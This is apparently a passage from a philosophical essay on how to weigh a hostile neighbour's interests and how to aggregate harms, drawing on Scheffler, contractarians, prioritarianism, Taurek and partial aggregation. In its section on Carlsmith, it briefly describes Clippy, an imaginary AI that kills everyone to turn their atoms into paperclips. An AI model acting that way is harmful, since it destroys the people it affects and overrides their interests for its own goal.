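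The permission also seems useless when Ana is choosing between Boris and Carl, since she has nothing to lose that M could multiply. But Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, reads Scheffler's permission as covering everything a person naturally wants, including things outside her narrow self-interest. Helping Boris might upset Ana as much as a harm of 10 would. Treating Carl instead makes the others worse off by 95, which is Boris's leg minus Carl's finger. If M is 10, her upset counts as 100, so she may let Boris lose his leg.

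Scheffler has a way to avoid this. He thinks the permission should cover only some projects, and that a moral theory needn't make room for those of, for example, a sadist who tortures political prisoners for a living. If a theory needn't make room for Boris's malice, it needn't make room for Ana's either. But if she is frightened of being alone with him, that is a real burden on her, though she could ask a nurse to give him the medicine.

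The permission also doesn't fully protect Ana's refusal to serve a hostile aim. Suppose again that a fire would cost her 60 and give each hostile neighbour 10. If M is 2 and the neighbours' satisfaction counts, she may clear the dry brush as long as there are no more than twelve of them. With thirteen, clearing it would deprive them of 130, which is more than 2 × 60, so she would have to leave the brush. Giving herself more weight only raises the number of neighbours she can refuse. To refuse any number of them, she needs a reason to leave malice out, such as Harsanyi's, and Dora could use that reason too.

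Another problem is that Scheffler's formula depends only on the size of the losses, not on who causes them. Kagan objects that if you may keep $10,000 instead of saving a stranger's life, you may apparently also kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Similarly, if Ana may keep her own medicine and let Boris lose his leg, she may apparently also steal Boris's medicine to save her foot.

In an essay added to a later edition of his book, Scheffler replies that the two choices rarely require equal sacrifices. Giving up an inheritance that you could get only by murder spares you horror, shame and probably prison, so it is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up money you already have. This reply is weakest between enemies, because people may feel little shame about hurting someone who hates them. Scheffler also considers a "no-harm" version of the permission, which allows people to favour themselves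 only if this doesn't harm others, except where the harm produces the best outcome overall. He once rejected this version because he thought any reason for it would also show that, in general, harming is worse than allowing harm, but he no longer finds that objection conclusive. The no-harm version gives a much more sensible result here, because Ana may keep her own dose but not take his.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a single multiple can be right for every case. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) raises a new objection to Scheffler's account and proposes a permission with non-proportional weights. Neither version gives Ana a reason to rank Boris below Carl.

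### People outside the terms of cooperation

Contractarians come closer to giving her one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, they think self-interested people have reason to accept moral rules because everyone is vulnerable to attack and can gain from working together. Gauthier (1983) argues in *The Incompleat Egoist* that a rational person will act on moral principles in cooperative dealings, provided she expects others to do the same. If Boris won't, Ana seems to have no reason to follow those principles in dealing with him.

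Hobbes is blunter, saying that a man who breaks his agreements and thinks it reasonable to do so can't expect any society to accept him, except by mistake. He also compares people to building stones. Just as builders throw away a stone that is too jagged to fit and too hard to shape, he says, society may cast out a man who stubbornly keeps things that others need and he doesn't.

This is much harsher than saying that Boris's leg counts for half. Someone outside the agreement has no claims under it, and Hobbes expects him to die. A person who is merely liable to defensive harm is still protected from unnecessary or disproportionate harm.

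Boris can hate Ana and still have a reason to cooperate with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls and Gauthier consider envy, spite and vengefulness irrational because they make cooperation for mutual advantage impossible. That seems too strong. Suppose a shared well would be worth 10 units each to Ana and Boris, and every unit she gains bothers him as much as losing half a unit. He still comes out ahead by 10 − 5 = 5, so he has a reason to help dig. He would refuse equal shares only if he minded her gain more than he valued his own. The encyclopedia also notes that these emotions are common, so a theory that sets them aside applies to far fewer people.

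Contractarianism also often excludes the wrong people. Each member has to benefit from including the others, so to be included a person must be able to contribute something or at least cause trouble. The encyclopedia notes that this threatens to leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. A gentle neighbour who is too ill to work might have no claim on Ana, while Boris would have one if he is a good plumber.

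### A hostile neighbour who keeps every rule

Suppose Boris pays his debts, keeps his promises and takes his turn repairing the flood wall. He would be glad if lightning struck Ana's house, but he would never set fire to it himself. He meets Gauthier's condition for being included in the agreement, because Ana can expect him to follow the rules. His hatred matters only as evidence that he might stop following them. Years of good behaviour are better evidence of what he will do, and people tend to overestimate how hostile their opponents are.

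Hobbes does care about what people feel. One of his laws forbids showing hatred or contempt "by deed, word, countenance, or gesture", because such signs provoke fights. Scowling at a man across the street would break this law, and so would refusing him medicine to show contempt for him. Hobbes also holds that his laws bind the conscience, so a man can break one by doing something permitted that he believes is forbidden. Inwardly, the laws require a sincere effort to keep them. A man who hopes lightning will harm his enemy but would never start a fire himself may well be making that effort.

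Other parts of the same chapter count against excluding him. Hobbes denies that people may break faith with heretics or with those who usually break their own agreements. He says that a fault serious enough to cancel an agreement should have prevented it from being made. So if Ana already knew that Boris hated her when they agreed to share the well, she can't use his hatred as an excuse to cut him off. Hobbes also says that nobody making peace should keep a right that he would deny to others. If Ana may ignore the claims of anyone who hates her, Boris may ignore the claims of anyone who hates him, and he might sincerely think that Ana does.

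The contractarian answer therefore gives Ana little reason to exclude Boris if he only hopes she comes to harm. It allows her to exclude people who won't cooperate, but he does cooperate, and he may need a doctor as much as she needs a plumber.

### Love of enemies and straightforwardness

In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells his listeners to love their enemies and pray for those who persecute them, because God gives sunshine and rain to good and bad people alike. By this teaching, Ana should imitate God's generosity, which doesn't depend on how people behave, whereas the contractarian first asks whether they will return it.

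An impartial Ana could treat Boris's leg and go on disliking him, but the Gospel also requires goodwill. It doesn't require her to put him ahead of Carl, since the rain falls on both of them, or to help him burn her house. She can pray for him without praying that he succeeds in harming her. If Ana loves Boris, she will want his life to go well, and she may reasonably think it would go better without the hatred.

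Confucius gives a cooler answer in the *Analects*, a collection of sayings attributed to him and his followers. When someone asks him about repaying resentment with virtue, which other translators render as "kindness", he asks what one would then use to repay virtue. He recommends repaying virtue with virtue and resentment with "straightforwardness" in Eno's (2015) translation, *The Analects of Confucius*, or "uprightness" in other versions. The advice seems to be that Ana should give Boris whatever is right and keep her special kindness for people who have been kind to her.

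A straightforward Ana would still treat the leg, because straightforwardness does not mean revenge. Elsewhere in Eno's translation, Confucius calls it "confusion" to cherish someone and wish him life while also hating him and wishing him death. He tells a follower not to do to others what he would not want done to himself, and he says that when the masses hate someone, one must investigate the case.

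The two answers differ over what she does afterwards. Suppose Boris and Carl are both recovering at home, and Carl has often helped her in the past. On the Confucian answer, she can take soup to Carl and leave Boris to his own family, while the Gospel suggests she should take some to both.

*What Does It Mean to "Respond to Enmity with Excellence"?*, an online discussion of Chinese philosophy, contrasts the Confucian reply with the *Daodejing*, a Daoist classic that recommends answering enmity with excellence. It raises the possibility that people would lose their motivation to behave well if enemies were treated the same as friends, and the question of whether Confucius would still object if the Daoist method produced more harmony. The worry about motivation is reasonable for favours, since Carl might well resent Boris getting the same thanks for doing nothing. It is much weaker for medicine,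 because few people are kind to their neighbours only so that they will get medical care later.

### Different wishes and attacks

Carlsmith combines some of this generosity with firm limits. *Being nicer than Clippy* is about how people should treat AI systems whose values differ from theirs, but it draws mostly on how people already treat one another. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power could also kill everyone for their atoms, because human bodies are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

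Carlsmith thinks that nice people differ from Clippy in more than what they want to make. They give other people's values some *intrinsic weight*, so if aliens don't want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons could outweigh it. Nice people will also help others on their own terms when it requires little sacrifice, and won't enslave or oppress them. But he rejects preference utilitarianism, which counts everybody's preferences and nothing else, partly because of sadists.

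His main example is a group of kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding humans who like paperclips. They spend their own money filling their gardens and garages with boxes of them, which is odd in the way that collecting stamps is odd. Someone who wants to stop them has what Carlsmith calls a *meddling preference*, much like the prude's wish about what the lewd man reads. A liberal society should leave the paperclip lovers alone.

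Carlsmith then makes the case harder by supposing that the paperclip lovers are so productive that they come to own most of the world's wealth, without force or fraud. Everyone else keeps a secure and very large garden, but most of the resources of the future go into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. Even so, he says that competing with these people for resources is different from defending oneself against an invader, and different again from becoming the aggressor to stop them. In a note to *Being nicer than Clippy*, he says that if five people break into your house to kill you, you may kill all five if you have to, but you may not run over five people on your way to hospital to save your own life.

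Carlsmith would not tolerate people who want to murder everyone, people who demand slaves, or "sadists who want to use their backyards as torture chambers". Owning the backyard doesn't give the sadist the right to torture someone there, because the victim has boundaries too. Carlsmith admits that setting these limits takes work and relies on particular human values, so his liberalism is not neutral between all ways of life.

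Boris falls between these examples. He behaves like the paperclip lovers, but he wants something closer to what the sadists want. He isn't breaking the law or directly hurting anyone, so the usual liberal standards suggest that Ana should tolerate him. She can also give his ordinary values some weight and treat his leg, which takes her very little effort. His hope for a fire is different, because Carlsmith says we shouldn't adopt other people's preferences as our own, especially when what they want is evil and not merely pointless. This leaves open whether an evil wish has a little weight or none, but either way Ana needn't help with the fire.

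The comparison with the paperclip lovers fails if people like Boris become powerful. Ana would be safe among paperclip lovers as long as everyone respected property, because they can get what they want in their own gardens. Boris wants something that can happen only in Ana's garden. If he and his friends lawfully became a majority, they could get it only by changing the rules that protect her, so she would have good reason to resist giving them that power even if none of them had ever broken a law.

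## Adding up harms of different sizes

Even if Ana keeps Boris from gaining power over her, she still has to weigh his needs against other people's. That was easy when Boris would lose a leg and Carl would lose a finger. It is harder when one person would lose a lot and several others would each lose less, or when some of them were already badly off.

### The plain sum and the priority view

The simplest method is to give everyone a weight of 1 and add up their welfare, as utilitarians do. On this *plain sum*, only the size of a loss matters, so losing 32 units is equally bad whether the person had 36 or 81.

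Many philosophers think the loss matters more when it happens to the person who had 36. They don't mean that he feels it more, since the units already measure how much he loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines this *priority view* with a function g, which transforms each person's welfare before the addition:

G(x) = g(u1(x)) + g(u2(x)) + ... + g(un(x))

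The function always rises, so more welfare is always better, but it is *concave*, which means that each extra unit of welfare adds less than the one before. The square root is a simple example.

| Fall in welfare | Units lost | Loss after the square root | Small losses needed to outweigh it, plain sum | Small losses needed, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 to 49 | 32 | 9 − 7 = 2 | 4 | 5 |
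| 36 to 4 | 32 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 81 to 72.25 (the small loss) | 8.75 | 9 − 8.5 = 0.5 | | |

If we simply add the losses, four small ones total 35, which is more than either large loss. If we first take the square root of each level, four small losses equal the fall from 81 to 49, so five are needed to outweigh it. Eight equal the fall from 36 to 4, so nine are needed to outweigh that one.

The priority view is a family of views, one for each g, and the choice of g can change the answer. In a 1991 lecture that made the view well known, Derek Parfit put numbers to an example of Thomas Nagel's. A parent can move to the city, where a healthy child will be at 20 and a sick child at 10, or to the suburbs, where they will be at 25 and 9. The suburbs have the higher plain total, 34 against 30, and the priority view is supposed to explain why the city might still be better. But the suburbs also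 score higher under the square root, by 8 to about 7.6. Under a more sharply curved function, g(u) = −1/u, the city comes out only just ahead. So anyone who thinks the city is clearly right must give the sick child far more priority than the square root does.

Parfit compared low welfare to high altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. Similarly, a loss matters more when it falls on someone whose welfare is low, whether or not anyone else is doing better. Ana can therefore ignore the welfare of people her choice won't affect.

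### The size of a loss and where it leaves someone

Calling one harm more severe than another can mean that the victim loses more or that the victim ends up worse off. The two large losses in the table are equally severe in the first sense, but ending up at 4 is much worse than ending up at 49. The priority view takes into account both the size of the loss and where it leaves the victim. A fall from 10 to 4 also leaves someone at 4, but after taking square roots it counts for only about 1.2, compared with 2 for the fall from 81 to 49.

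A rule called *leximin* considers only how well off people are. It compares the worst-off people first and considers the next worst off only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the case of Darsh, who has the same serious illness as a group of others and also gets headaches. A pill could either stop his headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure the whole group. Under leximin, Darsh gets the pill even if it could have cured thousands, which seems far too strict.

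Ana's choice between Boris and Carl stays the same unless their levels are very far apart. With the square root, if Carl were at 5 and Boris at 900, Carl would get the dose to save his finger, because his fall to 0 would count as a loss of 2.2 and Boris's fall to 800 as a loss of only 1.7. But if Boris is unhappier than Carl, as a man consumed by hatred may well be, the priority view makes his claim stronger.

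### Permanence and probability

A lost leg is worse than a broken one mainly because it never grows back. If u measures welfare over a whole life, as it usually does in the priority view, it already includes the permanence. Losing 2.5 units a year for forty years adds up to 100, while a break that is four times as bad while it lasts but heals in three months adds up to 2.5. If Ana multiplied the 100 because the harm was permanent, she would count its permanence twice.

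Whole lives also matter when deciding who is badly off. In an example from Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), many people spent yesterday in agony while one man had only minor pain. Today we can spare him a day of agony or spare each of them a day of minor pain. If we help them, he will be the worst off today. But over the two days he will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain, the same as each of them will have had if we help him. So he can't claim priority because he would be the worst off.

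In the plain sum, Ana multiplies each harm by its probability. If Boris had only a 10% chance of losing his leg without the dose, his expected harm would be 10, which is still more than Carl's 5. If Boris's chance were below 5%, Carl should get the dose.

On the priority view, she also has to decide whether to apply g before or after the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of Anandi, who is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and needs treatment before anyone knows which. One treatment would leave her welfare at 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight, and the other would leave it at 2 or 10. The second gives her higher expected welfare, 6 against 5.5, but averaging the square roots favors the first, 2.32 against 2.29. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that nobody else is involved, so there is no reason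 to choose the treatment with worse prospects for her.

Averaging each person's welfare first and applying g afterwards solves that problem but creates another. Suppose a coin toss will put one of two people at 80 and the other at 20, while a safe option puts both at 46. Each person's expected welfare from the toss is 50, so this method ranks the toss higher. But however the coin lands, the priority view ranks the result below the safe option, since √80 + √20 is about 13.4 and √46 + √46 is about 13.6.

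A third method avoids both results. For each outcome, Ana finds the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be as good as that outcome, then averages those levels. If she uses the square root, 80 and 20 are as good as 45 each. She should therefore choose the safe 46, even though the toss gives both people better prospects.

If the value of a gamble for a person is their expected welfare, every version of the priority view must sometimes either rank an option higher even though it turns out worse whatever happens, or rank an option lower even though it gives everyone better prospects. Ranking options by the plain sum of welfare never does either, which may be the best argument for it. Prioritarians can reply that the same difficulty arises for anyone who thinks that moving a unit of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, which is a very natural view.

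### Whether the numbers count

On either method, a second victim with the same loss at the same level doubles the total. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that the number of victims matters in itself. In his example, he has enough of a drug to save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. If all six were strangers, he would toss a coin, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

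Suppose the drug belonged to David. Taurek thinks David may keep it, and that it would be no use telling him that five deaths are worse than one, because he could ask "Worse for whom?" If David may save himself, Taurek sees no reason why a different owner couldn't take his side, perhaps just because she likes him. Taurek also denies that suffering adds up across people. Many minor headaches in different people don't give anyone a migraine, and none of the five would lose more by dying than David would.

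Parfit replies that David may keep the drug because his own life is at stake. A stranger wouldn't lose her life by saving the five, so this permission doesn't extend to her. If it did, Ana would be allowed to let Boris and four other neighbours die because she liked David better.

Parfit also points out that we already add up suffering within one life. Fifty headaches over a year can be worse for someone than a single migraine, although they never feel them all at once. If a total can matter when nobody feels it all at one time, it is hard to see why one person has to feel all of it for it to matter.

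His best-known reply is that we save the five because we give equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, doubts that equality settles the question. Majority voting treats voters equally, since it makes no difference who casts which vote, but so does a rule that gives everyone a veto. Taurek's view is like the veto rule, because on it one person's claim to life is enough to cancel any duty to save a larger group instead.

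Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue that an additional life should break a tie. Suppose Ana can save either Al or Bob, so their claims balance. If Cait is then stranded with Bob and Ana still has no duty to save the two of them, Cait's life has made no difference to what Ana should do. Muñoz replies that tie-breaking is a separate principle from equality. He seems right, but tie-breaking is attractive on its own, and Cait could fairly complain if Ana ignored it.

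Denying it also makes comparisons awkward. If saving Al is as good as saving Bob, and saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Bob alone, then saving both ought to be better than saving Al. In *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, Muñoz (2022) agrees that Taurek can't accept this reasoning but thinks his view could survive with a suitable account of value.

*Save the Five* argues from chances instead. A die roll has sent one of six strangers to a small island and the other five to a large one, and we have to send a rescue ship to one of the islands before anyone knows who is where. Alex, one of the six, has a 5/6 chance of rescue if the ship goes to the large island and a 1/6 chance if it goes to the small one. If our choice affected only him, we should obviously give him the better chance. The same is true of each of the other five, and sending the ship to the large island gives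 all six the better chance.

Taurek could accept this and say that the duty to save the five no longer holds once we know who is on which island. But learning a name or seeing a photograph seems too trivial to cancel that duty. According to *Save the Five*, his most promising reply is that we would have to know the people well, which would restrict his view to unusual cases. Ana's town may be one of these cases, since she knows her neighbours. This argument therefore helps her less than the tie-breaker does.

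Taurek also objects that counting treats people like valuables in a burning house. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that we can add up people's interests without treating people as interchangeable. Someone with enough antidote for only one of two poison victims should feel torn, because each victim matters separately, even if the total is the same whichever one is saved. Defenders of partial aggregation add up equal losses but deny that any number of headaches could outweigh a death.

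### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) distinguishes comparisons of *levels*, such as whether Boris is better off than Carl, from comparisons of *units*, such as whether Boris loses more than Carl. The plain sum requires only comparisons of units, but the priority view requires comparisons of levels too. Suppose Ana thinks the man falls from 36 to 4, but he really falls from 100 to 68. He still loses 32 units, so the plain sum stays the same. But the difference between the square roots of his two levels shrinks from 4 to about 1.75, so four small losses are enough to outweigh his loss, instead of nine.

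Hedonists might make these comparisons by looking for similarities between people's brain states. The task is harder for those who think welfare consists in satisfied preferences, because Boris's preferences rank outcomes for Boris, Carl's rank them for Carl, and neither ranking shows how Boris's gains and losses compare in size with Carl's. Harsanyi's solution was to imagine being each person, with that person's attitudes.

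Harsanyi thought that everyone who did this would ultimately have the same preferences between being one person and being another. Greaves and Lederman disagree. They argue that his method must either override some people's preferences about their own lives, leave much welfare incomparable, or connect preferences with welfare in a very unattractive way.

They don't conclude that comparison is impossible. If Donald gives $5 towards a mosquito net, he clearly loses less than a child at risk of malaria can expect to gain. Ana's comparison of a leg with a finger is almost as clear, since her estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of twenty to change who should get the dose. The plain sum of four small losses exceeds the large loss by only 35 to 32, so a much smaller error could reverse that result. A government would have to make such comparisons for a whole population if it ranked policies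 by either method, as Adler describes in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, or if it gave people votes in proportion to their stakes.

The philosopher John Broome raises a deeper doubt, which is that the priority view becomes the plain sum if we use the word "welfare" for g(u). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a measure of welfare has to be plausible on its own, before anyone uses it to rank outcomes. That seems right, but then anyone who thinks the fall from 36 to 4 is worse must be able to say whether the man loses more or his loss matters more, and many people will find it hard to tell.

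### A miserable man's disappointment

Suppose Ana is at 81 and a house fire would bring her down to 64. Boris is at 16, and if her house doesn't burn, his disappointment will bring him down to 4. On the plain sum, Ana would lose 17 if the house burned and Boris would lose 12 if it didn't, so she should clear the dry brush. If we take square roots before subtracting, her loss is 9 − 8 = 1 and his is 4 − 2 = 2, so she should let the house burn.

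Giving priority to the worse off therefore makes hostile wishes a more serious problem when the person who has them is unhappy. Changing g would not solve it, because the problem is whether Boris's disappointment should count in u at all. If Harsanyi is right to leave malice out, Boris stays at 16 in the calculation and Ana should save her house. Greaves and Lederman say that a preference theory of welfare should count only self-regarding preferences, which would exclude Boris's hope for a fire. But that restriction might not exclude the misery he feels when the hope fails, and Ng would count that misery.

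Considering Boris's character would be a further step. Arneson's *Prioritarianism* separates the idea that gains matter more for people who are badly off from the idea that they matter more for people who try hard to be decent. Someone who accepts only the first idea would give a miserable Boris more weight than a contented Carl.

Even if Ana refuses to count his disappointment as a reason for a fire, she has to decide whether it makes him worse off when she weighs other harms to him. If an untreated illness would lower his wellbeing by 3 units, that loss counts about two and a half times as much if he starts at 4 as it does if he starts at 16. His misery is real, and his illness can be treated without a fire, so there is a case for giving him extra priority, though it may seem perverse to do so because he is miserable that her house is still standing.

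## Whether many small losses can outweigh one large one

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him very painful electric shocks. To free him, his rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injuries won't get worse if they wait, but the shocks will continue.

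Suppose the extra hour is a loss of 100 units to Jones, and each viewer would lose a ten-thousandth of a unit by missing part of the match. The losses of a million viewers would then equal Jones's. World Cup matches have far bigger audiences, so if we simply add up the losses, the rescuers should wait. On the priority view, the number of viewers needed to outweigh Jones's loss is different, but a large enough audience would still do so. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free Jones at once, however many people are watching.

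### Comparing claims one person at a time

Scanlon, a contractualist, thinks people may object to a moral principle only because of what it would do to some individual. Each viewer can complain about missing fifteen minutes of football, but nobody can complain about the viewers' total loss, because no one person suffers it. Jones's complaint is stronger than any single viewer's, so the size of the audience doesn't matter.

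But the same reasoning seems to imply that if Jones were dying, the rescuers would have to save him even if a billion people were paralysed as a result, because his complaint would still be stronger than that of any one of them. Scanlon avoids this by allowing that a smaller harm can be serious enough to be "relevant" to a larger one, in which case the number of people who would suffer it matters.

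In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) remarks that Scanlon still has to fit this exception into his contractualism. The programme for a Manchester workshop, *Partial Aggregation* (Bourguignon, Harney and Mossé 2025), lists this among the open questions. Henning (2023) suggests that numbers could matter in a different way, because the people affected would choose to save the larger group if each had an equal vote. That is appealing when everyone faces the same harm, but the viewers could outvote Jones on the transmitter.

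### Claims that are close enough

The best-known version of partial aggregation is in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014). On this view, a person's claim is stronger the more he would gain from help and the worse off he would be without it. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. Ana should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims and ignore the rest.

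Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides what is "strong enough" by asking how far people may favour themselves. A man who is about to become paraplegic may use his own medicine on himself even if a stranger will die without it, but a man with a headache may not. So when Ana imagines being each of them in turn, she can sympathise with the first man's wish to favour himself, but not with the second's.

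If a million people have headaches, each of them ought to agree that the dying stranger's claim comes before his own, so there is no real conflict and Ana should save the stranger. If the harm is paraplegia instead, each person is permitted to put himself first. The conflict therefore remains, and Voorhoeve resolves it by adding up the claims.

The philosopher Frances Kamm gives a similar reason for ignoring sore throats when a life is at stake, which is that each of us has a duty to put up with one to save somebody. But she also thinks that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia couldn't outweigh one death. Voorhoeve calls this absurd in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*. He seems right, at least if we ignore sore throats because people have a duty to bear them, since nobody has a duty to become paraplegic to save a stranger.

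Ana could apply Voorhoeve's view in four steps:

1. Work out what each person would lose if she chose the other option, giving extra weight to people who are badly off.
2. For each person, find the largest loss among those she can't help if she helps him.
3. Ask whether he could permissibly spare himself instead of that one stranger. If not, ignore his claim.
4. Add up the remaining claims on each side and choose the side with the larger total.

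Voorhoeve gives no formula for the third step, but Scheffler's multiple M, the extra weight people may give their own interests, provides one. A person's claim counts when M times his loss is at least as large as the stranger's loss. Suppose M is 20, and death is a loss of 1,000, losing an arm 100 and losing a finger 5. Losing an arm then counts against a death, because 20 × 100 = 2,000, but losing a finger doesn't, because 20 × 5 = 100. An M of 20 is high, since it would let Carl keep a dose of his own to save his finger while Boris lost a leg.

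### Lives, arms and fingers

In *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, Kowalczyk (2024) imagines three islands whose people urgently need medicine. Without it, the one person on island A will die, a thousand people on B will each lose an arm, and a million on C will each lose a finger. With these numbers, Ana chooses between any two islands as follows.

| Choice | Does the smaller loss count? | Totals she compares | Whom she should save |
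|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Yes: 20 × 100 is more than 1,000 | 1,000 against 100,000 | The arms on B |
| B or C | Yes: 20 × 5 equals 100 | 100,000 against 5,000,000 | The fingers on C |
| A or C | No: 20 × 5 is less than 1,000 | 1,000 against nothing | The life on A |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. A lower M would still produce a circle, but among harms closer in size. If M is 2, a loss of 500 counts against one of 1,000, and 250 counts against 500, but 250 doesn't count against 1,000.

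If Ana could reach all three islands, Voorhoeve would send her to B, because the fingers don't count when she could save a life instead, and the arms outweigh the life. If she couldn't reach A, he would send her to C, because the fingers would then count and would outweigh the arms. So whether she should save the arms or the fingers depends on whether she could have saved the person on A, who dies either way.

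Derek Parfit, Alastair Norcross and John Halstead all object to this. Suppose Ana doesn't know whether she can reach A. On Voorhoeve's view, she should find out, even though she already knows she won't go there. It is also odd that respect for a dying man should require her to save other people's arms.

Voorhoeve replies with an example about a spare room. Taking in an asylum seeker for a few months would be generous but not a duty, and you decide you'd rather live alone. Then a friend asks to stay, and you once promised him he could. You may not break your promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to take in the asylum seeker. Since your home will be disrupted either way, you would rather do the greater good, so you take her in. Your friend's request has changed what you should do, even though you turn him down. It would also make sense to check whether he had asked, even if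 you knew you would refuse.

The example shows that an option can matter without being chosen, but it is less convincing as a defence of Ana's choice. In the spare room, the promise removes your excuse for staying alone. On the islands, Ana has no interests of her own at stake, so she has no such excuse to lose, and the million people on C can complain that she would have saved their fingers if it weren't for someone she is leaving to die. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, also argues that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems his circular pattern of choice creates.

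Tomlin is more forgiving, because even a utilitarian can choose in a circle. Suppose three people want the same prize, and everyone else would be happiest if the first won and least happy if the third did. A utilitarian choosing between any two would normally follow that order, but if the third would be utterly miserable at losing to the first in particular, she should choose the third over the first. This defence would fit an envious Boris well, but it depends on treating "losing to the first" as a different result from merely losing. A defender of Voorhoeve could likewise say that saving fingers while a man dies is a different act from saving fingers when nobody is dying.

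Another response is to look for a ranking of outcomes that contains no cycles. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, distinguishes *quantitative* aggregation, which roughly depends on how many people benefit, from *ratio* aggregation, which roughly depends on what share of the population they are. Given the standard assumptions of social choice theory, Sakamoto proves that only ratio aggregation is compatible with a minimal limit on sacrificing one person for the small gains of many. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a consistent ranking that gives Jones some protection. It is less clear why shares should matter morally, because Jones's shocks hurt just as much in a small country as in a large one.

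### Adding the same claim to both sides

In the cases so far, everyone on the same island faces the same loss. Tomlin points out that when losses differ within a group, it is unclear which claim to compare a smaller claim with.

Suppose one person on a northern island is dying and ten people on a southern island will each lose an arm. Both sides total 1,000, so Ana may go to either island. She then learns that one more person in the north and a billion more in the south will each lose a finger. If she compares each person's loss with the largest loss on the other island, the northern finger counts against an arm, but the billion southern fingers don't count against a life. The north now totals 1,005 and the south still totals 1,000, so Ana must go north because of one finger, despite the billion fingers in the south.

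She could instead compare everyone with the largest loss on either island, so that equal losses always count equally. But suppose 300 people in the north will each lose a finger, for a total of 1,500, and twelve in the south will each lose an arm, for a total of 1,200. The rescue boat heads north. Then the crew hear that someone in the north is also dying. Because a life is now at stake, the fingers no longer count, and the northern total falls to 1,000, so the boat has to turn south because the north has one more person to save.

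Tomlin calls the dying person "a moral repellent". He accepted views like Voorhoeve's until he worked out these cases. The other rules he tries have similar problems.

One possible solution is to let a small claim count against some competing claims but not others. James Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, calls this *local* relevance, in contrast to *global* relevance, where a claim counts either in the whole decision or not at all. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, proposes a local rule called Match by Closeness, which sets opposing claims against each other, starting with those most similar in strength. In the boat case, the twelve arms cancel 240 of the northern fingers. That leaves sixty fingers and a dying person in the north and nobody in the south, so the boat keeps going. In the billion-fingers case, the single northern finger cancels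 one of the southern ones and no longer decides the outcome.

The rule has a problem, which Joe Horton had argued was fatal to every view of this kind. In Hart's example, five people losing a limb outweigh one dying patient, and in a separate choice, a thousand people losing a finger outweigh a hundred facing paraplegia. If the hospital merges the wards, Ana has to save either both winning groups or both losing groups. Match by Closeness sets the lost limbs against the paraplegias, which leaves only the lost fingers to set against the death, and they can't count against it. Under the rule, Ana should therefore save the dying patient and the hundred facing paraplegia, even though each group loses when the choices are separate.

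Hart thinks partial aggregationists can accept this result. He compares it to a football match in which one team is better in every position but loses because the other team plays well together. Similarly, he thinks, a death affects whether fingers matter. The comparison makes the result less mysterious, but we have independent evidence that footballers affect each other's play. Our only evidence that a death can stop fingers from mattering is the moral judgement about deaths and fingers that Hart wants to explain.

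These views are also hard to apply to a budget. Tomlin imagines a hospital with $1 million, two patients who each need a $500,000 operation to survive, and a billion people who each want a headache pill costing a tenth of a cent. The hospital could treat any two of these people, so no two of them compete directly. If it compares every claim with the largest one, it may ignore cheap treatments for the sake of a dying patient whom it will save anyway. Bourguignon and colleagues list articles by Kirsten Mann that extend partial aggregation to budgets of this kind and to choices with several options. Mann (2026) summarizes her doctoral thesis in *The Relevance View* and presents the subject as a question about the structure of reasons.

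### Risks and repeated choices

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that partial aggregation also conflicts with what we think about small risks. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, restates the argument in three cases, where N is some enormous number:

- You can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-N chance of killing somebody else. It seems fine to snap, since people take risks like this when they drive to buy someone an aspirin.
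- By snapping, you can cure N headaches, but one person out of N others will certainly die. A partial aggregationist says you must not snap.
- You walk down a corridor with N buttons. Each one cures one person's headache and gives another person one of the N tickets in a lottery whose winner dies.

Pressing any one button seems just like snapping in the first case, so you may press it. But pressing them all cures N headaches and certainly kills someone, just as in the second case.

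Wu shows that the problem doesn't depend on risk. Suppose Ana accepts that twenty lost arms outweigh one lost life, that twenty lost fingers outweigh one lost arm, and that no number of lost fingers outweighs a lost life. She has to make three choices about different groups of people.

| Day | She saves | She could have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
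| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |
| Total | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers |

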